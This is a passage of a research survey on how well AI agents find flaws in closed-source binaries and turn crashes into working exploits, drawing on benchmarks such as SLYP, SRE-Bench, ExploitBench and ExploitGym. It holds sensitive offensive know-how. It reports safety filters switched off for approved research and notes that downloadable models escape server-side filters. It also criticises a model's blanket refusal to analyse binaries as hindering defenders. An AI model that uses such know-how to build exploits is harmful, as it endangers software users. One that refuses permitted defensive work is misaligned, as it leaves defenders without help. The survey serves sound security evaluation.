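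Chance explained much of the failure. When clearbluejar scanned the right file again, Gemma found the flaw in 17 of 17 runs, and GPT-OSS-20B's finding passed review in 11 of 14. Adding a step to check whether an attacker could reach the suspect code cut Gemma's 30 findings to five. The step also kept the Mythos flaw when clearbluejar supplied that finding separately. These results support Fort's view that the surrounding system matters a great deal, though clearbluejar sells courses on building such systems and so also has an interest in that conclusion.

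AISLE has outside evidence that its product works. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) credits AISLE with six of 18 recently disclosed vulnerabilities in the file-transfer library curl. Fort's *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days* attributes three of FreeBSD's eight April 2026 security advisories to AISLE and three to Anthropic. But AISLE made these discoveries with its full commercial system, so they aren't evidence that a small model in a simple scanner could do the same.

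The claim that the system matters more than the model is also AISLE's sales argument, and its *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* repeats the eight-model result as marketing. Anthropic likewise benefits from impressive claims about Mythos. Mythos also produced false alarms. AISLE cites curl's lead developer as saying that only one of the five "confirmed" flaws from a Mythos scan of curl was a real vulnerability, and that its severity was low.

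None of these tests ran Mythos and a small model over the same whole program with equal budgets, so the size of Mythos's lead in discovery remains unclear. There is less disagreement about exploitation, and Fort accepts that building a sophisticated exploit may depend more on having a frontier model.

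## How well do AI agents find flaws in programs without source code?

Most security benchmarks for AI agents supply source code, so their scores do not transfer directly to commercial binaries, which attackers often target. Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* that 46.5% of the vulnerabilities in the US government's catalogue of flaws exploited in real attacks come from vendors that do not release source code. Several studies from 2026 have tested agents on binaries. The agents found real flaws in every study, but the studies differ in how much information the binaries still contained and how the researchers decided that a finding was real.

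### Race conditions in 20 Windows components

Lee and colleagues built SLYP, an agent that finds and confirms flaws in closed-source software, and tested it on 20 components from ten Windows services. These services accept requests from programs with fewer rights, so a memory flaw in a service can let an ordinary program gain that service's rights.

The team looked for race conditions, flaws that appear only when two operations overlap. For example, two windows of the photo viewer might be able to replace the same stored caption. Each frees the memory that holds the old caption, reserves new memory and copies the new text into it. If one window frees the new memory while the other is still copying into it, the text is written to memory that the viewer has already freed. To find such a flaw, an agent has to notice that two pieces of code share data and that nothing makes one wait for the other.

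The components had 379 functions that outside programs could call, of which 64 were vulnerable. Lee and colleagues ran SLYP on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 and compared it with the general coding agents Codex and Claude Code on the same models. To confirm a flaw, an agent had to write a program that made the service crash under a debugger. Triggering a race condition often requires a particular pair of functions, so the team grouped the flaws into 40 cases for this step.

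| Model | Agent | Vulnerable functions found (of 64) | False alarms | Cases confirmed (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 61 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex with SLYP's tools | 64 | 7 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | SLYP without its special tools | 62 | 6 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | SLYP | 64 | 2 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 49 | 17 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code with SLYP's tools | 62 | 4 | 26 |
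| Claude Opus 4.6 | SLYP without its special tools | 59 | 10 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | SLYP | 64 | 4 | 27 |

In the setting that found the most functions, the static analyser found 35 and raised 216 false alarms. It flagged every function that used shared data without consistent locking, because it could not distinguish dangerous uses from harmless ones. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model the team tried in SLYP, found 42 functions with seven false alarms.

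About one function in six was vulnerable, a far higher share than in most software. With GPT-5.4, SLYP wrongly flagged two of the 315 sound functions, or 0.6%. At that rate, it would raise about 63 false alarms in the hypothetical program with 10,000 functions and 20 flaws, so only about a quarter of its alarms would be real. That would still be much better than the detectors discussed earlier, and SLYP could reject some of the false alarms by trying to cause a crash.

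The perfect score of 64 is measured against a list of vulnerable functions that combines what SLYP, Codex and Claude Code found with flaws that other researchers had already reported. A flaw that all of them missed would not be on the list. The team confirmed each entry by building a crashing input, and Microsoft's security team gave the final confirmation. Lee and colleagues ran each agent three times and counted only its best run on each component, so a single run would probably find fewer flaws.

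SLYP used the debugging symbols that Microsoft publishes for Windows, which supply the names of many functions, so the binaries were not fully stripped. Attackers can download the same symbols, so the test was realistic for Windows. Many other vendors publish no symbols, and the results may not carry over to their products.

### Does the model or the scaffold deserve the credit?

AI agents perform differently at finding flaws and confirming them. With GPT-5.4, plain Codex found 61 of the 64 functions using little more than a decompiler, so the model accounts for most of SLYP's discoveries. The software around the model mattered more with Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Code found 49 functions, SLYP without its special tools found 59, and Claude Code with those tools found 62.

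Whether agents could confirm flaws depended mainly on their tools. Codex and Claude Code confirmed nothing in their default form because they could not compile a test program, run it against the service and see what happened. They also lacked the information needed to start the components. Their score of zero therefore reflects the test setup and is weak evidence of what the models can do. When Lee and colleagues gave both agents a way to run their test programs, each confirmed 13 cases. With all of SLYP's tools, they came within one case of SLYP. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, so SLYP's design seems to have added little once every agent had the same tools.

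The model still made a large difference when the tools stayed the same. The team ran SLYP on six models, and four of them found all 64 functions. Of those four, Claude Sonnet 4.6 confirmed 40% of the cases, the two GPT models 57.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 67.5%. Claude Haiku 4.5 found about two-thirds of the functions but confirmed only 12.5% of the cases. Among these models, success at finding flaws was a poor guide to whether a model could use them to crash a program.

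SLYP also found flaws outside the benchmark. The team reported 39 zero-days to Microsoft: 24 in the benchmark's components, seven in other Windows services and eight in kernel drivers, which run with the highest privileges. By the time the paper appeared, Microsoft had listed 23 of them in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities and paid $203,000 in rewards. One of the kernel flaws duplicated an existing report. For the drivers, the team changed the agent's instructions but wrote no new tools.

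This is strong evidence that agents can find previously unknown flaws in closed software. SLYP's success rate is unknown because Lee and colleagues do not say how many other components it searched without finding anything. Researchers who knew Windows well chose the targets and specified the kinds of flaw to look for, which a beginner with the same model would have had to do first.

### Known flaws in stripped programs

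Zheng and colleagues collected 20 known out-of-bounds flaws from ten open-source projects, compiled the vulnerable versions and removed their symbols. Their system, Veritas, found 18 of the 20 flaws.

Veritas starts with ordinary static analysis, which traces how input data reaches memory operations. GPT-5.4 then reads the functions along each trace and judges whether an access could go out of bounds. Finally, a group of agents tries to trigger each suspected flaw while the program runs under a debugger and a memory checker.

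The tracing matters because related functions do not always call one another, as in the image reader described earlier. Zheng and colleagues tried a simpler approach, following function calls outward from the point where the program reads its input. They had to follow four levels of calls to include all 20 flaws, which gave the model an average of 409 functions to read, and the calls correctly connected the input to the dangerous operation in only six cases. Veritas's traces connected all 20 and averaged about five functions each.

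To establish that each flaw was real, the team reproduced a published crash for it and recorded the path from input to failure. One researcher wrote each record and another checked it, which took more than 40 working days in total. For programs containing nine of the flaws, Veritas tested all 623 suspected flaws it had flagged and confirmed none that were false. It flagged 3,344 in the other programs, and the team tested a tenth of these and found two false positives. If that sample is typical, testing the rest would produce about 20.

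Most of the cost again came from testing suspicions. Forming each one cost about $0.30 in model fees and took 30 seconds, while testing it cost $1.79 and took more than four and a half minutes. Testing all 3,967 would cost about $7,100, or nearly $400 for each of the 18 flaws.

AFL++ found only two of the flaws, but on a much smaller budget. It ran for eight hours on three processor cores for each flaw, which would cost about $1.20 at the five cents per CPU-hour used earlier. The team also compiled the programs without optimisation, although vendors normally optimise software before release. Unoptimised code has a clearer structure for a decompiler to recover, so Veritas would probably find less than 90% of the flaws in commercial binaries.

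Even with the source code, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 found seven of the 20 flaws, and Codex found five. Claude Code misjudged one program even though the decisive detail was visible in the source. The program reads a count from a file, multiplies it by eight to decide how many bytes to reserve, and then fills eight bytes for each item counted. A 64-bit number cannot hold 2⁶⁴, so for a count of 2⁶¹ the product wraps around to zero. The program then reserves no space and writes past the end of it. Claude Code saw that the reserved space and the amount written depended on the same count, and concluded that they would always match.

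Veritas also found a previously unknown flaw in an Apple library for reading 3D scenes, whose source code was not available to the team. The flaw received an entry in the public catalogue. This is a single case, but it shows that the method can work on an ordinary commercial binary.

### 1,274 findings in router firmware

Firmware, the software built into a device, is a common target because people rarely update it. *Feedback-Driven Execution for LLM-Based Binary Analysis* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) ran an agent system called FORGE on 3,457 firmware binaries from Netgear, D-Link, TP-Link and Tenda, and reported 1,274 vulnerabilities in 591 of them.

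The researchers could not check every finding, so they sampled 350. Two reviewers independently looked for a path by which an attacker's input could reach a dangerous operation, and a finding was accepted only if both found one. They accepted 59% of the buffer overflows, 81% of the command injections (flaws that let an attacker insert commands for the device to run) and 68% of the rest. Weighting these rates by the number of findings in each group gives an overall precision of about 72%, which corresponds to roughly 920 real flaws. Operation Mango, an older tool that does not use AI, raised 2,017 alarms on the same collection, and the researchers estimate that 43% of them were real.

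This is a looser standard than a crash, so the true precision may be lower than 72%. The researchers also had no complete list of the firmware's flaws, so nobody can calculate FORGE's recall. Some of the findings may be duplicates, because devices from one vendor often share code.

More than half of the findings were command injections. Memory defences do little to stop an attacker from exploiting these flaws, as was true of the command injection that Mayhem found. FORGE's precision was also highest for this group. The study did not test whether an attacker could reach the flaws on a working device, where a login page might block access.

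FORGE divides its work among many agents, each of which follows one piece of a path and reports back to the agent that created it. On a sample of 500 binaries, the full system produced an average of 136 verified findings, while a single agent using the same model produced 1.3. The two probably had unequal budgets, since each agent could take at most 30 steps on a task, while the full system used about 464 steps on average, spread over 34 agents. The comparison shows that dividing the work lets a model keep going for longer, but not how well one agent would have done with 464 steps.

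### Understanding a binary is a separate skill

An analyst has to work out what a binary does before they can find a flaw in it. This is called reverse engineering, and several benchmarks test it separately. Many use puzzles from hacking competitions in which the player analyses a small program to recover a secret string, called a flag.

In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 88 such puzzles. Claude Opus 4.7 solved the most, at 62.4%. The team also recorded how far each attempt got through eight stages, from identifying the file type to submitting the flag. On hard puzzles, agents usually recovered the program's structure but failed to understand its logic. A coding model from OpenAI completed the largest share of the stages but solved the fewest puzzles, because it often stopped before turning its work into an answer.

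Models relied partly on memory for some of their successes. They could state the flags of some puzzles in one public collection after seeing only the descriptions. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 93% of that collection and 48% of a harder one, where Benkraouda and colleagues found little sign of memorised answers. The difference in difficulty may explain much of that gap, but the memorised flags make the 93% score hard to interpret.

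Agents can often do without a decompiler. In *Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection*, Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues tested agents on 24 puzzles from 2025 competitions, allowing up to three attempts at each. Claude Code solved 15 with a decompiler and 17 without one, and Codex solved 14 either way. The difference for Claude Code is too small to show that removing the decompiler helps, but removing it clearly didn't do much harm. In one puzzle, the decompiler's output wrongly suggested that a decoy function checked the player's input, and several agents worked out an answer that satisfied the decoy. Claude Code solved that puzzle only when it had to read the machine instructions directly.

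Agents also move through a program differently from people. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) found that strong agents jumped between unrelated functions more often than human analysts and returned to earlier functions less often. The agents did not examine significantly more of the program. The study used only two small puzzles, so these findings may not hold for a large application.

Spence and colleagues built a harder test, SRE-Bench, to avoid both leaked answers and toy programs. Experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing 19 unpublished programs, averaging about 17,000 lines. The team compiled them in different ways to make 262 binaries, some with extra protection against analysis, and set six tasks for each. The tasks, such as decoding a private file format or writing a client for an unknown network protocol, don't require the agent to find a vulnerability.

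| Model | Binaries graded (of 262) | All six tasks solved | Share of graded | Share of all 262 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 181 | 149 | 82.3% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 254 | 80 | 31.5% | 30.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 223 | 60 | 26.9% | 22.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 256 | 32 | 12.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 262 | 10 | 3.8% | 3.8% |

The last two columns differ mainly because some models refused tasks on safety grounds. Spence and colleagues exclude those binaries, while the public leaderboard, Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026), counts them as failures. GPT-6 Astra's 82.3% could overstate its ability because it had no graded results for any of the games, a category in which GPT-5.6 Sol never completed all six tasks. But Spence and colleagues also report runs with the safeguards switched off and no spending limit. In those runs, GPT-6 Astra solved 88% of the binaries on an average attempt and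 99.2% at least once in four attempts, while Claude Opus 5.5 reached 82.1% and 98.1%. Someone using a model on an unknown program would have no answer key, so they would still have to work out which of the four attempts was right.

These results suggest that reverse engineering was a serious obstacle for most models in mid-2026 but only a minor one for the strongest. The team included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but the test programs were private and the grading was automated, which leaves less room for bias. In the public test, the models all had the same tools. Vals AI notes that strong and weak models alike used decompilers in nearly every run, so access to tools doesn't explain the gap between them.

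More effort helped on SRE-Bench, though it had helped little in Reveree, where Benkraouda and colleagues gave failed attempts more money or more rounds and only 10% to 15% of them then succeeded. On SRE-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards solved 5.8% of the binaries at a medium reasoning setting and 55.8% at the maximum. The most likely explanation for the difference is that newer models make better use of extra time, although extra time may also help more with SRE-Bench's larger programs.

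SRE-Bench also measures how stripping a program's symbols affects an agent's score. Stripping had no effect on GPT-6 Astra, but lowered the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 by 10% to 15%. The four weakest models, which seem to depend heavily on names, lost 50% to 71%. Optimisation barely affected the four strongest models. Deliberate protection was a much bigger obstacle, cutting GPT-5.6 Sol's average from 4.69 tasks out of six to 2.50, and Claude Fable 5.1's from 5.33 to 0.32. GPT-6 Astra's average fell by only 0.10, but it spent 1.5 times as much for each task it solved.

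Stripping its software therefore gives a vendor some protection against cheap models but little against the best ones. The programs tested, however, were far smaller than a browser or an operating system. It is also easier to check whether a model understands a program's file format than whether it understands the program well enough to spot a subtle mistake.

### Closed software and Anthropic's restrictions

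Anthropic has also described finding flaws in closed-source software, but has given few figures. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Mythos Preview could reverse-engineer closed-source programs, and that Anthropic was disclosing flaws to closed-source vendors as well as open-source projects. They worked offline and followed the vendors' rules for outside researchers. They withheld the details because more than 99% of all the flaws they had found were still unpatched.

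The best-documented results come from open-source software. In the standard set-up for finding zero-days, the model had the project's source code and could run the program to check suspected flaws. The tests on OSS-Fuzz projects and Firefox also used open-source software. These results therefore don't measure how well Mythos Preview finds flaws in binaries, and Anthropic's statement about closed-source software is hard to check until the company publishes the cases.

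Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released to the public in 2026, will look for vulnerabilities in source code but blocks the same request for a compiled binary, as SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs, but Falls Short* reports. thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* quotes the company's reason, which is that searching binaries is "more commonly an offensive technique". Developers normally have the source of their own programs, so the rule affects them little, but it hinders defenders who need to check products they have bought. Because of the block, a public model's performance on binaries may also understate what the same model could otherwise do.

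### One flaw in three forms

None of these studies tests the same agent on the same flaws in source code, in a binary with symbols and in a stripped binary, so they don't show how much of an agent's ability to find flaws is lost without source code. SRE-Bench compares binaries with and without symbols, but it tests how well agents understand programs rather than whether they find flaws. SLYP used binaries with symbols, while BinaryAudit used stripped ones.

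Zheng and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of removing source code. They gave Claude Code extra instructions for reviewing code and ran it on the source code containing their 20 flaws, then gave it binary-analysis tools and different instructions and ran it on the stripped programs. It found five flaws each time, but only two were the same, so it found three only in the source code and three only in the stripped programs. Those six flaws are far too few to show which version is easier, and the different instructions could explain the results anyway.

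A proper test would keep the model, instructions and budget fixed as far as possible, repeat each run, and require a crash as proof. Suppose an agent confirmed 60 of 100 flaws with source code, 54 in binaries with symbols (such as function names), and 30 in binaries stripped of them. Most of the drop would then come from removing the symbols, and vendors would gain more from stripping their programs than from keeping the source secret. If the agent instead confirmed only 32 flaws in binaries with symbols, removing the symbols would make little difference.

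The main difficulty is again that a model may have seen published code during training. Spence and colleagues measured how much this can help. Agents needed about $2 and ten minutes to analyse a lightly altered copy of a well-known compression program, while the same task on a private program took 10 to 30 times as much time and money. Private programs like theirs would avoid the problem, but the tester would have to plant the flaws, as LAVA does. Newly discovered flaws in open-source projects would be more realistic, though the tester would need to run all three versions before publishing the fix.

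## How far do AI agents get from a crash to a working exploit?

At the start of 2026, AI agents could often crash a program but seldom take control of it. By the spring, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had each built working exploits for more than 100 known flaws in tests with the usual defences switched off, and later models have done better. Several new benchmarks measure how far agents get beyond a crash. Their scores differ widely because the agents start with different information and have to meet different standards.

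### What crash counts leave out

Flaws that crash a program vary greatly in how useful they are to an attacker. In FFmpeg, a widely used video library, Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw that fuzzers and human reviewers had missed. Carlini and colleagues report that the flaw lets an attacker write only a few bytes to the wrong place in memory, and they expected it to be hard to exploit. The model also found a memory flaw in a virtual machine monitor, which isolates cloud customers who share hardware, but it failed to build a working exploit. A test that counted only crashes would score both as complete successes.

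Crash counts can also miss dangerous flaws. V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, contains compilers that turn a web page's code into machine code, and a flaw in one of them may produce wrong instructions without causing a crash. Lee and Brumley found that agents rarely crashed V8 with such flaws, but Mythos Preview exploited three of them to run its own code.

### CyberGym's rise from 20% to saturation

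CyberGym, a forerunner of ExploitGym, is the best-known benchmark that tests only whether agents can cause a crash. It has 1,507 known flaws in 188 projects. The agent gets the source code and a description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it. The best system solved about 20% in 2025. *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's April 2026 report on Mythos Preview, gives scores of 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, 67% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 83% for Mythos Preview.

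Some of that rise may have come from larger budgets, since the original tests allowed only about 100 steps and $2 per task. Newer models' training data may also have included descriptions of some of the flaws. Even so, reproducing a described flaw had clearly become routine for the strongest models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, no longer includes CyberGym because scores were too close to the maximum.

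According to the research group Epoch AI, Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, but this was hard to see at first because many of the benchmarks people initially used to compare them were nearly saturated. The gap became visible on ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

### Where agents stalled in 28 competition challenges

*Where Do LLM Agents Fail in Binary Exploitation?*, a 2026 security conference poster by Fujiwara, Nishizaka and Sugiyama, reports how far agents got in 28 hacking-competition challenges. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.3 each had up to three 60-minute attempts. The competitions all took place after the models' training data ended, so the models are unlikely to have seen the solutions. To succeed, an agent had to attack a program over a network and retrieve a random secret. Two specialists read the logs of the failed attempts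 to find the last stage the agent completed in each.

| Stage reached (of 28 challenges) | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Found the flaw | 27 | 26 |
| Triggered it with a PoC | 26 | 26 |
| Learned a randomised address | 15 | 18 |
| Built a primitive | 12 | 19 |
| Retrieved the secret | 11 | 16 |

Claude Code's success rate can be split into one factor for each stage:

11/28 = 27/28 × 26/27 × 15/26 × 12/15 × 11/12

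Claude Code's success rate was lowest by far, at 58% (15/26), for learning an address that randomisation had hidden. If it had managed this in 90% of the challenges where it had a PoC, with the same success rates at later stages, it would have solved about 17 challenges instead of 11. Finding the flaw in all 28 challenges would have added less than one to the number solved. The estimate of 17 is probably too high, because challenges that are hard at one stage may also be hard at the next.

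Agents often tried to go straight from the flaw to full control without first learning the addresses they needed. In heap challenges, triggering the flaw sometimes damaged the program's records of its memory. In one such case, Claude Code kept repeating the same failing approach because it didn't recognise the cause. Claude Code solved none of the seven heap challenges and Codex solved two. Neither solved any of the three JavaScript engine challenges.

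When Fujiwara and colleagues doubled the time limit to 120 minutes, Claude Code's total rose from 11 to 16 and Codex's from 16 to 23. They reran only the challenges that an agent had failed, so the new attempts could add successes but not lose any. Part of the gain may therefore have come from trying again rather than from the extra time.

For eight of the hardest challenges, the team also gave each agent the logs of its own failed attempts. The success rate per attempt rose from 2% to 26%, and the agents solved five more challenges. A real attacker can keep notes and try again for weeks, so tests that allow only a few short, separate attempts probably understate how much the same model could help a patient attacker.

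Competition programs are much smaller than commercial software, and their designers make sure each contains an exploitable flaw. The results are good evidence that exploitation was harder than discovery in small programs. In a large program, finding the flaw could again be the main obstacle.

### Did Mythos Preview exploit 18 V8 flaws or 21?

ExploitBench tests agents on production software with its defences on. Lee and Brumley tested nine models on 41 V8 flaws, all reported in 2024 or later. The agent received the source code, prebuilt copies of V8 and the patch. It had 300 turns per attempt, each consisting of one round of thinking and one tool use. Each model had three attempts at each flaw, and Lee and Brumley credited it with each of the 16 capabilities it demonstrated at least once.

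The table shows how many of the 41 flaws six of the models took to each level in the main test:

| Model | Triggered the flaw | Primitive inside V8's sandbox | Primitive outside it | Ran own code | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
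| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 | $35 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0.81 |

In this test, GPT-5.5 triggered almost three-quarters as many flaws as Mythos Preview, but it got past V8's sandbox on only two of them and never achieved arbitrary code execution.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives Mythos Preview a total of 21 flaws instead of 18. Both figures are correct, because Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, also counted flaws that it exploited in a coached version of Lee and Brumley's test. In that version, the software reminded the agent to submit its work, warned it when its turns were running low and asked it to continue if it stopped early. Mythos Preview ran its own code on 16 flaws in the coached version, so it must have exploited 13 flaws in both versions (18 + 16 − 21), five only in the main version and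 three only in the coached one. The total of 21 comes from six attempts per flaw, so 18 is the fair figure to compare with the other models' main results.

Coaching raised the number of flaws on which GPT-5.5 built a primitive inside the sandbox from 13 to 22, but cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 16 to 8, partly because more of Gemini's runs ended in connection errors. When Lee and Brumley ran GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold, it did exploit one flaw to run its own code. Cheng and colleagues mention a second such flaw on the public scoreboard, which may include later results.

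Some of the flaws have public write-ups, so models may have memorised parts of the solutions. The checks make plain copying ineffective by running each submission with three different memory layouts and giving credit only if it works in all of them. In 429 cases, an agent wrote a fixed address into its submission, and none of these earned credit that way. General techniques learned in training could still help, as they help human specialists. Mythos Preview once carried out a plan that Lee had privately discussed with another specialist and dismissed as too complex, which is hard to explain as copying.

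Lee and Brumley argue that the other models lacked the necessary reasoning ability rather than time. Their better evidence is that the failed attempts did not cluster at the 300-turn limit. They also say that each step took about ten times as many turns as the one before, but their averages show much smaller increases. Mythos Preview needed 63 turns on average to reach the faulty code, 139 to build its first primitive inside the sandbox and 206 to build one outside it. A higher turn limit might therefore help weaker models more than Lee and Brumley suggest.

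A newer model, Mythos 5.1, did much better. Anthropic reports that it ran its own code in 222 of 410 attempts (54%) across both versions of the test. Each flaw had ten attempts, so the model must have exploited at least 23 of the 41 flaws. Mythos Preview got past the sandbox at all in only a third of its attempts on the main version (41 of 123).

Running code inside V8 is roughly equivalent to controlling one browser tab. An attacker would still need to escape the browser's outer sandbox to reach the rest of the computer, and ExploitBench doesn't test that escape.

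### ExploitGym with the defences off and on

ExploitGym covers more software, with 898 tasks drawn from ordinary programs (520), V8 (185) and the Linux kernel (193). Wang and colleagues gave each agent an input that triggers a vulnerability and two hours to turn it into an exploit. They switched off defences such as address randomisation and V8's sandbox for the main run, then turned them on and repeated every task that a model had solved.

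| Model | Solved, defences off | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Still solved, defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 107 | 38 | 12 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

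With the defences on, Mythos Preview kept 29% of its successes and GPT-5.5 kept 18%. This is strong evidence that ordinary mitigations still stop many AI-built exploits, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain because Wang and colleagues made only one attempt at each task, and an agent that succeeds once may fail the second time under the same conditions. Repeating the solved tasks with the defences still off would have shown how much of the drop was due to chance. Wang and colleagues also did not retry tasks that a model failed in the main run, so the results may miss a few successes with the defences on.

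Mythos Preview's lead depends partly on what counts as success. To solve a task, an agent had to retrieve a protected secret using the flaw it had been given, but agents often found an easier flaw nearby and used that instead. Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120. Counting secrets retrieved through any flaw, the totals were much closer, at 226 and 210. The distinction would matter to a defender assessing how serious a particular flaw is, but not to an attacker.

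Other details complicate the comparison. Cheng and colleagues write that all models had identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues note that Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions. A model judged whether each exploit used the intended flaw. Wang and colleagues tested two such judges against human experts on 58 cases. Codex agreed with the experts every time, but Claude Code wrongly accepted two exploits that used an unrelated flaw. Only the Claude judge checked Anthropic's runs, so Mythos Preview's total of 157 may be a few too high.

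The scores also depend on persistence and willingness, as well as ability. Claude Opus 4.7 solved fewer tasks than the older Opus 4.6 because it often decided early that a flaw was not exploitable. It spent an average of 14 minutes per task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds.

Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the 898 flaws (17%), but some of the flaws may be unexploitable, in which case its success rate on the exploitable ones was higher. All the models together, including some longer runs, exploited 239. Within V8, agents did better on flaws reported by people than on those found by a fuzzer. Wang and colleagues think the fuzzer's crashes were often less useful to an attacker, which fits the low share of exploitable crashes in studies from before language models.

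Extra time helped Mythos Preview far more than Opus 4.6. With a six-hour limit, Mythos Preview had solved 127 tasks after two hours and 204 after six, and it was still solving new ones near the end. Opus 4.6 had solved 15 after two hours and 16 after six. In the main run, Mythos Preview had solved 157 tasks by the two-hour mark, 30 more than in the six-hour run. Chance may explain the difference, or the model may have worked differently with a later deadline.

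For the main results, the developers had switched off their safety filters for approved research. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's standard filters back on for GPT-5.5, it produced no exploits. The filters stopped 88.2% of the attempts before the agent used any tools, and the rest never got beyond preliminary investigation. Wang and colleagues used their normal prompts and did not try to disguise the task, so the result shows that the filters work against someone who asks openly but gives little indication of how they would hold up against a determined attacker. Filters on a company's servers also can't restrict a model that anyone can download, such as GLM 5.3. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes using that model to attack Firefox.

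### Anthropic's tests on OSS-Fuzz projects and Firefox

Anthropic's own test on OSS-Fuzz projects covers both discovery and the first steps of exploitation. The agent has to find a flaw in fully patched software and exploit it as far as it can. For the April results, Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 projects. They graded the worst crash on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash (tier 1) to complete control over what the program executes next (tier 5).

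Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 each reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases, tier 2 in about 100 and tier 3 once. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2, a little over twice as many as either earlier model. It also produced a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and ten at tier 5, the highest tier, which neither earlier model reached.

A smaller version of the test from September separates the two skills more clearly. It has about 830 entry points, all with inputs already known to cause crashes, but the agent doesn't see those inputs. Anthropic defines its five grades as causing a memory-safety crash, writing to memory, controlling a pointer, writing a chosen value to a chosen place, and controlling what the program executes.

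| Model | Attempts with at least a crash | Attempts with the top grade |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 |

The three models crashed programs equally often, but Mythos 5.1 reached the top grade about four times as often as Opus 5 (17 to 4), a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Its lead over the third model, 17 to 13, could easily be chance. Mythos 5.1 is probably better at taking a flaw further, though it may also choose more promising flaws. Even the top grade falls short of a finished exploit, because the attacker must still use control of the program to do something useful.

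The Firefox test starts from known crashes. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the browser in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. Anthropic then asked the same model to exploit flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, and it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it built 181 working exploits and gained partial control of the processor's state in 29 more attempts.

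The standard version of the test consists of 250 attempts, five for each of 50 groups of crashes. If Mythos Preview's results come from that version, its success rate was 72%. Among more recent models, Opus 5 succeeded in 131 attempts (52%), Mythos 5 in 221 (88%) and Mythos 5.1 in 245 (98%).

These gains are very large, but the task is easier than attacking a real Firefox user. The tests ran the JavaScript engine without the browser's process sandbox or several other defences. The agent may also look through the supplied crashes and choose the most useful one, so a few good flaws could account for many of the 245 successes. Still, choosing among crashes is part of an attacker's work, and Opus 4.6 had almost always failed at the whole task.

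### How the design of a test changes the score

The four public tests differ in nearly every respect that could affect a score:

| Test | What the agent starts with | What counts as success | Who decides | Defences | Limit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Source code and a description | A crash | Fixed check | Not relevant | About 100 steps and $2 |
| Competition challenges | A vulnerable program on a network | A retrieved secret | Fixed check | On in many challenges | 60 minutes |
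| ExploitBench | Source code, builds and the patch | Any of 16 capabilities | Fixed checks | On | 300 turns |
| ExploitGym | Source code, a description and a crashing input | A retrieved secret, using the given flaw | Fixed check, then a model judge | Off in the main run | Two hours |

The V8 results in ExploitBench and ExploitGym show how much a benchmark's design can matter. With V8's defences on, Mythos Preview exploited 18 of 41 flaws (44%) in ExploitBench but 17 of 185 (9%) in ExploitGym. Neither percentage is a general success rate against V8, because the benchmarks selected and tested flaws differently. ExploitBench supplied the patch and counted the best of three attempts. It also drew its flaws from a public tracker of V8 exploits, so they were probably more exploitable on average than ExploitGym's, many of which came from a fuzzer. ExploitGym turned the defences on only for the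 38 V8 flaws that the model had already exploited without them.

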